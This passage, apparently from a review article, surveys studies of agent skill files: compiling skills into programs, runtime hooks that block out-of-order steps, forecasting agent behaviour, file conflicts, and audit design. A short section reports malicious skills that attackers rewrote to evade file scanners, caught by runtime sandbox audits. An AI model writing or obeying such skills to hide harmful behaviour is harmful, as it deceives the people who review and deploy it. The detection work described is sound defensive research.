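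The researchers tested 11 public skills for regulatory, scientific and clinical work. Each skill had three tasks, and each task ran three times, for 99 runs per configuration. Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B carried out the tasks, either reading SKILL.md in a basic agent loop or running the compiled program.

With SKILL.md, the four models satisfied 26.2% to 54.0% of the applicable requirements on average. They all scored 100% with programs compiled by Opus 5, and between 96.4% and 100% with programs compiled by GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Improving the prose helped far less, as GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 37.2% after an optimiser spent 45 trials rewriting the skills to raise this score.

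Each model call in the compiled programs was four to six times smaller, because it included only the material for that step. Total token use fell by 21% to 45% for three of the models, not counting compilation. For Llama it rose to 2.13 times the original, mainly because Llama had previously been stopping before it completed the procedure.

Dantanarayana and colleagues also ran all 87 SkillsBench tasks, with an agent that had to choose and call the compiled skills itself. Compared with providing the skills as text, compiling them raised the average share of checks passed by 35.7 percentage points for GPT-4o, 34.1 for Llama, 20.8 for Opus 5 and 3.5 for GLM-5.2. These gains are in addition to any benefit from the text. The averages include checks passed on partly solved tasks, which SkillsBench's usual pass rates don't count.

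### How much the perfect score means

The researchers chose 11 skills that suited their method. For each one, following the procedure is part of doing the job correctly, and the skill gives enough guidance to carry it out from start to finish. They don't claim that these skills represent public skills in general, many of which offer advice about style or method that leaves a compiler little to enforce.

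Much of the score also follows from how the programs work. Opus 5 built 83.7% of the requirements into its programs' structure, so the required steps or model calls had to happen whenever their conditions were met. A high score on these requirements confirms that the programs ran as designed.

The remaining 16.3% were only instructions to the model, as they would be in SKILL.md. The score also counted wrong branch choices and inadequate model outputs as failures, so it is surprising that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, made no scored mistake in 99 runs. Short, focused requests may have made the model's judgments easy. GPT-5, which scored every requirement, may also have been too lenient. It could look at the program as well as the trace, so a well-built program might have led it to score the model's actions more generously. Domain experts corrected GPT-5's draft list of requirements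 but did not check its scores.

The compiler can also misread the skill. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs left out 2.5% of the requirements altogether. The structural checks can't rule this out, because they compare the program with the compiler's reading of the skill. The researchers didn't measure whether the compilers had added rules that the skill doesn't contain. Someone who wants to know what the agent will do must now compare the program with SKILL.md, and do so again whenever the author changes SKILL.md.

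### Execution or a clearer text?

Compiling a skill also makes its order and conditions explicit, which might help a model even if no program enforced them. *HEXIS* tests this directly. WorldBuilder013 and Li had Claude Fable 5.1 compile four skills into machines, for spreadsheets, mathematics, data analysis and questions about long documents, and refine the machines using practice runs. The model qwen3.6-flash then worked from the original skill, from a written description of the machine, or inside the machine. The results below are averages over the four benchmarks.

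| What the model received | Tasks solved | Runs meeting all checked requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Original skill as text | 44% | 66% |
| Compiled machine as text | 47% | 68% |
| Compiled machine, executed | 64% | 96% |

Most of the gain came from letting the program control the steps. The written machine contained the same information, including anything learned from the practice runs, but helped only slightly. This makes it less likely that compiled skills help weaker models merely because a stronger model has read the skill for them.

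Programs checked the requirements in this test, which avoids the problem of a lenient AI judge. But they checked file delivery, output formats and tool use, not every step of the skill. Meeting these requirements also did not guarantee a correct answer. On the mathematics problems, the written machine raised the share of compliant runs from 45.5% to 82.6%, but the share of correct answers fell from 44.6% to 33.9%.

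Zhou, Yue and colleagues had more success with pseudocode in *Think with Skills* (2026). Before acting, the model rewrote the skill as a plan for the current task, with numbered steps, inputs and outputs, branches, and a test for each result. It then followed the plan itself, with no interpreter to enforce it. On SkillsBench, just instructing Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to work this way raised its success rate from 35% to 45%, and additional training on such plans raised it to 62%.

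If each task ran once, the standard error of the 10-point gain from prompting would be about 7 points, so the effect could be small. The study didn't measure whether the model followed its plans. The plans also help little in inspecting a skill in advance, because the model writes a new one for each task.

### Reliable programs and faulty translations

*Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of turning a written workflow into something an agent can run. The paper's compiler, ARTIC, specifies which earlier results each step may read and writes the choice of next step as code. In one medical workflow, a patient qualifies for complex care with a high risk score *or* a recent acute illness. An agent reading the text could mistake this for *and*, or be influenced by a doctor's note recommending a different programme. ARTIC's version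 applies the *or* in code and keeps the note out of that decision.

The 488 test cases came from 11 kinds of work, including customer service, hazardous goods and patient intake. The table shows the average percentage of cases resolved.

| Model | Original text | Text rewritten by an AI | Python written by a coding agent | ARTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62 | 66 | 73 | 85 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46 | 46 | 73 | 82 |
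| Qwen3-235B | 60 | 76 | 72 | 85 |

ARTIC improved on the original text by an average of 28 points. It also made results more repeatable. When one model attempted the 25 medical cases ten times, it got about 72% of them right in all ten attempts with ARTIC, compared with 16% with the original text.

The Python column shows that a program can be repeatable and wrong. The coding agent's programs resolved only 8% to 12% of the medical cases, compared with 36% to 48% for the original text. Xu and colleagues found that such programs often replaced the model's judgment with simple rules such as keyword matching. This changed the procedure, though it worked well where the workflow's own rules were simple, as in patient intake.

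ARTIC made translation errors of its own. In one draft, the program checked that a referral existed but not that it came from someone entitled to make one. The compiler caught this by generating a test referral from an unqualified person and having a model work through the original and the program separately. The answers differed, which pointed to the missing condition. A version of ARTIC without such validation scored 16 points lower. An inspector could test the expense program in the same way, using two ledgers that are off by $49 and $51.

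### Compiling from one completed run

A compiler that sees only a skill's text has to guess details such as file names and data formats. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this goes wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned SkillsBench skills into a mixture of programs and written steps before seeing any run. In 32 of 84 tasks, a program failed visibly and the model had to recover. In another ten, a program returned a wrong answer without raising an error, and nine of those tasks scored zero.

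The SkillCache system waits until the agent has completed the task once, then turns the mechanical steps of that run into programs and leaves judgments to the model. It replays the programs in a fresh copy of the task before keeping them. When the agent received the same request again, it used 81% fewer tokens with Sonnet 4.6 and 74% fewer with Claude Opus 4.8, while average scores hardly changed. SkillCache was designed to save money, and the study did not measure compliance with the skill.

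A program saved from one run may not work for other requests. When Ni and colleagues changed the data or parameters in a request, most of the saved programs still worked, but three from Sonnet gave wrong answers because they contained values from the first request. The replay hadn't revealed this because it used the original inputs. Suppose SkillCache compiled the expense skill from a month in which the ledger matched the bank statement. The replay would never reach the step of asking about a discrepancy, so it couldn't show whether the program still included that safeguard.

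### Checking steps with runtime hooks

A team can also leave the skill in prose and have the harness check the agent's actions. *SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with hooks, which run a check before each action and again when the agent tries to finish. A model first lists the skill's steps and their order. It then uses earlier successful and failed runs to identify which commands belong to each step and which mistakes are common.

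In one test, an agent analysing economic data tried to adjust for inflation before converting quarterly figures to annual ones. A hook blocked the action and identified the missing step, which the agent then completed. Hooks also give the agent advice at each step and prevent it from finishing while required steps are missing.

The researchers tested 15 SkillsBench skills with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in Codex. Average success rose from 62.6% to 77.7%, and token use rose by 8.7%. They included only skills that all four models completed at least once in five attempts, so the result applies to tasks that agents can do but don't do reliably.

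Much of the gain seems to come from the advice. Without it, the hooks still enforced the order and flagged past mistakes, but average success was 65.3%, compared with 73.5% when all the guidance was in the system prompt from the start. The advice came from 50 practice requests per skill, with programs to mark the results, which most skill authors don't have.

SkillSentry is also more permissive than a compiled program. It allows any action it doesn't recognise, and if an agent repeats an action that resembles a past mistake, the hook lets it through the second time. If the checker crashes, the agent carries on unchecked. SkillSentry also relies on the agent having chosen the right skill. A hook receives only tool calls, so, like a trace, it may not show whether the agent compared the totals. A team that needs the $50 rule to hold every time would want a stricter hook that blocks the template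 until a program has calculated the difference.

### When the author did not foresee the case

Code is most predictable in the situations its author anticipated. Suppose the bank statement is in euros. An agent working from prose might notice and convert the amounts, but the expense program would subtract euros from dollars and act on the result. If the original ledger were corrupted, the program would delete the only good copy, but a sensible agent might keep it. A program that hard-coded the method in the exam-scheduling task would have prevented GPT-5.5 from switching to the approximate method that worked.

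The warehouse inspection domain in the ARTIC study may show this drawback. Qwen3-235B resolved 80% of the cases with the original text but only 50% with the compiled workflow. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores to judgments that are hard for models, but that doesn't explain why the same model did better with the text. All three models scored exactly 50% with ARTIC, which suggests that the workflow's structure limited their scores.

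Some compiled systems return control to the model when a program fails. SkillCache hands back only the failed step, and did so in 11 of 481 runs. In the HEXIS tests with qwen3.6-flash, the model went back to interpreting the whole skill in two of 280 tasks. This fallback helps when the program crashes or reaches a limit, but not with the euro statement, where every line runs without error.

An author can prepare for such cases by letting the model answer "something is wrong here" and sending that answer to a person. The reader then has to check what the code does with that answer. In WorldBuilder013 and Li's state machine for mathematics problems, two model calls act as judges and may decline to give a verdict. If the first declines, the machine continues. If the second declines, the machine reads the answer file again and, after two more tries, marks the result as unverified. A "verified"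 result means only that the file contains the answer the model chose, which may be wrong.

How much to put in code depends on how serious a mistake would be. An unnecessary question is a minor mistake, so the $50 rule is worth enforcing even when an agent might have found a harmless explanation. Deciding which payments belong in the report requires knowing about that particular month, and fixed rules would probably do worse than the model. The case for enforcing deletion is less clear, because leaving bank details on the disk is a privacy risk but deleting the only good ledger can't be undone. The program could first check that the original still opens and, if it doesn't, ask the user before deleting anything.

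## How much can a reader of a skill store predict?

One way to test how well readers can predict an agent's behaviour from its skills is to collect their forecasts before the agent runs. Each reader studies the skill store and the task, then estimates how likely the agent is to load a particular skill, carry out each step, respect each prohibition and get the right result. The agent then attempts the task several times, and its traces and output files show how accurate the forecasts were.

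A second reader should forecast the same outcomes without seeing the skills. Otherwise, the first reader could get credit for predicting that a model will produce a correct expense report when it always does. Both readers need to know the model and the harness, so that the only difference in their information is the skills.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures the error in a set of probability forecasts:

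Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose the ledger and the bank statement differ by $180. A reader who hasn't seen the expense skill gives a 30% chance that the agent will stop and ask, while another who has seen step 3 gives a 90% chance. The agent asks in six of ten runs.

With the skill: (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

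Without the skill: (6 × 0.7² + 4 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.33

Reading the skill moved the forecast in the right direction but too far, so it was no more accurate. A forecast of 60% would have scored 0.24.

A forecaster can also score well just by knowing which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that tests of failure predictors often don't separate this knowledge from signs of failure specific to a run. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) trains predictors on task descriptions, using results from 5,230 tasks and 497 agent configurations. Such a predictor could supply the forecast made without the skills.

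### The closest studies

No published study appears to have fully tested how much a reader, whether a person or a model, can predict from skill files. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (2026) checked 878 cybersecurity skills for four kinds of help for readers: the basis for the skill's operation, its outputs, its limits and an example. Only 2.3% had all four. The study examined the files without testing any readers, and it calls for a controlled experiment with users.

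Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether a reader can predict how well a skill will work. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, they showed GPT-5.4 the text of two skills at a time and asked which would produce better performance. The 151 pairs came from household, spreadsheet, programming, web-search and tool-calling tasks, and the skills in each pair differed in measured benefit by more than half a percentage point. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 46.4% of the time, about what chance would give. When the difference was at least five percentage points, it chose correctly only 15.8% of the time.

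Chance differences between similar skills would bring its accuracy closer to 50%, so they can't explain the much lower figure. A few misleading skills could explain it, since the same skill may appear in several pairs. In one spreadsheet pair, the worse skill gave general advice such as "resolve the contract before coding". The better one warned that some programs don't evaluate formulas and told the agent to calculate the values first.

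GPT-5.4's accuracy rose to 73.8% when Huang and colleagues told it to look for explanations of why agents fail, specific actions, and bans on risky actions. They had chosen these criteria using results from the same pairs, so accuracy on new pairs would probably be lower. But adding the criteria to the instructions for writing skills improved results in all nine combinations of model and domain they tested, by 1.55 points on average. Skill text therefore contains useful clues, but the researchers needed measured results to find out which ones mattered.

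In *When Does a Skill Add Value?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to decide whether a skill would help with a particular task. In 14 of 15 combinations of agent and benchmark, the agents chose to use the skill on more than 91% of tasks. This was a reasonable policy, since always using the skill raised average success in all 15 combinations, but the agents' choices give little idea of which tasks will benefit.

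Xu and colleagues used records of earlier paired runs on up to six similar tasks to predict each task's gain. In 12 of the 15 combinations, these predictions ranked the gains better than the similarity between the task's wording and the skill's did. Wording similarity did better in the other three, which all involved the same programming benchmark.

Agents also tend to overestimate their own success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but achieved 22%. If a model reads skills for a reviewer, its predictions may also need to be corrected for overconfidence.

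### Conflicts inside a skill's folder

A reader's prediction can also be wrong because the skill's files contradict one another. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, used programs and language models to look for conflicts in 488 skills from GitHub and 87 from SkillsBench, then checked the findings by hand. They confirmed 1,182 conflicts, and about two thirds of the skills in each group had at least one.

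| Conflict between | Type | GitHub | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and code | Text promises something the code doesn't do | 24.5% | 45.6% |
| Text and code | The two contradict each other | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Text and code | Code does something the text doesn't mention | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Documents | Different definitions of a shared concept | 15.9% | 16.9% |
| Documents | Conflicting workflows | 7.9% | 1.2% |
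| Documents | Mismatched interfaces | 6.8% | 10.0% |
| Skill and environment | Wrong assumption about the environment | 26.8% | 13.1% |
| Skill and environment | Broken link to an outside resource | 4.3% | 1.9% |
| Skill and environment | Change in an outside service | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Skill and environment | Change in the version of required software | 1.8% | 0.0% |

The percentages are shares of the conflicts in each group. One charting skill listed two different versions of the same software library. It was also supposed to sort its data before drawing, but its example code didn't.

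The figures for undocumented code behaviour do not reliably measure how common it is, because Fan and colleagues left out most cases, considering them harmless. A security reviewer might disagree, because a script that does more than SKILL.md describes is a good place to hide an attack.

### The same defect in three models

To measure the harm, Fan and colleagues built 49 tasks, each around one defect in a GitHub skill. The easiest way to do each task involved the defect, and large inputs meant that avoiding it took a lot of work. They made a copy of each skill with only the defect repaired. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3.6-35B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran each task three times with no skill, with the original and with the repaired copy. Programs checked the results.

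The score is the average share of checks passed. The last two columns show how often the agent followed the defect and failed as a result, and how often it encountered the defect but still passed the related checks.

| Model | No skill | Original | Repaired | Followed | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 | 24% | 22% |
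| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 12% | 56% |

Even the defective skills helped all three models considerably. Repairing the defects added 0.136 to Haiku's score but only 0.023 to DeepSeek's. The models read the skill in 93% to 100% of runs, so they had nearly equal exposure to the defects but differed in what they did after reading it.

Suppose the expense skill says that its script removes duplicate payments, but the script doesn't. One model might run the script and report the inflated total, while another might notice the duplicate in the ledger and correct the total itself. Defects of this kind, where a skill describes a function that its code lacks, caused 41 of the 97 cases in which agents followed a defect and failed. Agents did better when the text and code directly contradicted each other, recovering in 13 of 18 cases.

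Fan and colleagues attribute the difference between models to capability. DeepSeek did best without a skill, so it may have been better at spotting and correcting errors. But Haiku, which also did better than Qwen without a skill, followed defects more often than Qwen did. Three models are too few to establish the explanation, and the traces don't show why a model trusted a faulty script. Researchers could test this directly by telling the same model to check the script's output and seeing whether it recovered more often.

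The paper also reports that nearly all the benefit of repairs came from runs that had failed by following a defect in the skill. This is largely because the paper counted a run in that group only if a related check failed with the original skill and passed with the repaired one, so repairs were bound to look useful there. Some of these pairs of runs may also have differed by chance. Average scores fell after the repair on 6 to 14 of the 49 tasks, depending on the model.

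### What a file scanner can miss

A scanner can find that two files disagree, but it can't tell whether an agent will reach the conflict or what the agent will do then. Fan and colleagues conclude that the number of inconsistencies predicts risk poorly. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because each task isolated one defect and they never compared skills with many defects to skills with few. The results do show that the same warning can deserve a different priority for each model, and that a team should test a repaired skill before trusting it.

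*Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) overstates the problem when it argues that nobody can observe a skill's deficiencies from its content alone. Anyone can see that a charting skill names two versions of its library, though seeing this doesn't tell them whether it will spoil a chart.

Running skills also helps find malicious ones. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) tested 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills in a sandbox, with tasks designed to expose suspicious behaviour. It classified 90.0% correctly, compared with 77.0% for the best file scanner. The published error rates imply that the runtime audit caught 44 of the 50 malicious skills and the scanner about 33. In another test, attackers rewrote 20 malicious skills to avoid detection. The file scanners mostly failed after one or two rewrites, but the runtime audit still caught 19 or 20.

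### The chance of meeting every requirement

A reader may want to know how likely an agent is to do everything a skill requires. The figures from Han and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Their tasks had 4.8 skill-exclusive requirements on average, and GPT-5.5 in Claude Code met 62.5% of requirements after loading the skill. If each requirement had the same chance and all were independent, the chance of meeting every one would be

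0.625^4.8 ≈ 0.10

or about 10%. This only illustrates the problem, because misses may cluster in the same runs. An average of 62.5% is compatible with anything from no complete runs to 62.5% of them.

Using the average number of requirements adds another error. If half the tasks have two requirements and half have eight, the average is five, and 0.625⁵ is about 10%. The correct figure is (0.625² + 0.625⁸) / 2, or about 21%. The 62.5% is also a weighted average, and the count of 4.8 may include prohibitions, which Han and colleagues score separately.

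To replace the estimate, researchers would need to repeat the runs and record whether each one met every requirement. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports such data for 842 tasks, each based on a different skill. With the skill, Claude Opus 4.8 met 85.7% of the criteria for finished work on average, but met all of them in only 40.9% of tasks. It met 87.9% of the criteria for how it did the work on average, and all of them in 27.7% of tasks.

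| Criteria for finished work | Opus 4.8 met all | Haiku 4.5 met all |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 48.4% | 26.3% |
| 6–7 | 32.1% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 38.2% | 11.5% |
| 9 | 43.4% | 6.6% |
| 10 or more | 40.7% | 6.5% |

Assuming that an agent meets each criterion independently of the others would be inaccurate here, especially for Opus. If it did, Opus would meet all the criteria in 0.857⁹, or 25%, of tasks with nine criteria, well below the actual 43.4%. Haiku would do so in 4%, closer to the actual 6.6%. Haiku clearly does worse with longer lists, but Opus shows little sign of a decline beyond six criteria.

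These all-or-nothing rates depend heavily on the judge. In a sample of 50 tasks, Opus met every criterion for finished work in 52% of cases according to GPT-5.5, 30% according to Sonnet 5.5, and 54% according to a human review.

### What the text leaves out

A forecast based only on the skill's text lacks several facts that can change the result:

- **The model and its version.** Huang and colleagues gave the same spreadsheet skill to six models. It raised Qwen3.5-35B's score by 9.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 1.8.
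- **The harness.** In the same study, spreadsheet skills written by GPT-5.4-mini raised GPT-5.4's score by 9.0 points in a simple Python harness but lowered it by 5.5 in Codex.
- **The other skills.** A similar skill can keep the agent from loading the right one, or supply an example that the agent copies. Someone who reads the whole store can at least look for this.
- **The surrounding instructions.** The reader may not know the system prompt, the agent's saved notes or what the user will say.
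- **What the agent can do without the skill.** In *SkillForgeBench*, Opus 4.8 met 79.8% of the criteria for finished work without a skill. A reader who predicted 85% with the skill would be almost exactly right, but someone who had never seen the skill could have come close.

Even a reader who knows which model and harness will be used needs to know how that combination behaves to predict what the agent will do. Past runs are a better source of that information than SKILL.md.

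### What reading does offer

Reading a skill's files is a good way to learn what the skill asks for. A reader can see its purpose, the tools it names and the permissions it requests, though the description may misstate what the body of the skill file says. Readers can predict what an agent will do more confidently from bundled scripts than from prose instructions. An openly dangerous step is reason enough to reject a skill.

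Permissions matter even when a skill's purpose is honest. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) separates harmful intent from the authority a skill gives an agent. An expense skill with access to every file on a company's server is risky even if it contains nothing malicious.

Reading also works well for comparing versions of a skill, as Lee stresses in the O'Reilly article. In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) used the text alone to score whether an edit moved a skill toward or away from seeking sensitive data. The direction of the score matched the label for 91.2% of 68 edits. The score is therefore useful for flagging edits, though it doesn't show how often an agent would act on them.

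Checking compliance also requires the skill's text. A reader can see from a trace that an agent left a temporary copy on the disk, but needs the skill to know that its author wanted the copy deleted.

General quality scores are less useful. *SkillGenBench* (2026) scored skills from their files, but the scores didn't match how well the skills helped an agent. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) had models grade files for clarity, error handling and cleanup steps. This revealed problems that simple format checks missed, but the scores depended on which model did the grading.

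### A practical audit

A team can combine reading with a modest number of runs.

| Part | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and scanning | Finds dangerous steps, excessive permissions and conflicts between files | Reviewer's time; little computing |
| Paired runs | Show whether the skill changes results | Many agent runs |
| Trace checks | Show which steps the agent carried out and where it went wrong | Writing and checking the tests |
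| Retesting | Shows whether earlier results still hold | Repeating the runs |

Reading comes first because it can eliminate a bad skill before anyone runs it. According to *SkillsMetric* (2026), a simple scanner can process more than 100 skills per second, compared with about one for a language model. The paper proposes sending the model only the roughly 2% of skills that the scanner can't classify confidently. That saves money, but an attack that the scanner confidently passes never reaches the model.

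A team can run the same prompt under the three conditions of *SkillBuffBench*: no skill, a hand-picked skill, and the agent's own choice from a library. The difference in results between the first two conditions estimates how much the skill can contribute, and the difference between the last two shows how much of that the agent loses by having to find the skill itself. *SkillTester* (2026) adds a sensible rule that a skill gets no credit for a success if the agent never invoked it.

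An audit of the expense skill might need five ledgers, including one with a $180 discrepancy and one with a bank statement in euros. Running each ledger ten times under each of the three conditions would make 150 runs. Agents in the tests by Fan and colleagues typically used between 316,000 and 472,000 tokens per run, so at 400,000 per run the audit would use about 60 million. Even with 150 runs, the difference in success rate between two conditions would have a standard error of up to 10 percentage points.

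The trace checks use the same runs. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) notes that opening a file doesn't prove the agent followed it. The model may not even have received the full text. In a run described in *AgentSpy* (2026), an agent printed a citation skill and a bibliography together, and the output was cut short. A good check for the expense skill would look for evidence that the agent asked the user the question, finished the template and deleted the copy.

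Safe runs should also be labeled by why they were safe. *SkillAudit* (2026) distinguishes an agent that refused a dangerous step from one that never reached it. A refusal means that safety depended on the model's judgment, but if the agent never reached the step, a different request might still trigger it.

A small audit can't show that a safeguard is highly reliable. If the agent asks about the discrepancy in all 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure. For a rule that must hold every time, compiling it into a program or enforcing it with a hook may take less work than testing the prose that thoroughly.

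The team should repeat the tests after any change to the model, and Lee recommends the same after changes to the harness. Reusing the saved ledgers and checks makes this less work than the first audit. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) describes another way to retest, in which a simulated user replays part of a recorded session with different agents. In a study with 16 people, 15 learned something new about the agents, and 12 found that a smaller, cheaper model was enough for their session.

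Retesting matters even when an agent has been consistent, because the next model may behave differently. Voria and colleagues found that agents followed most project instructions either always or never, so a few runs may often be enough to predict what one model will do with a step. If reviewers write down their forecasts before each round, the audit can also serve as the missing forecasting test, showing whether reading the skills improved their predictions.
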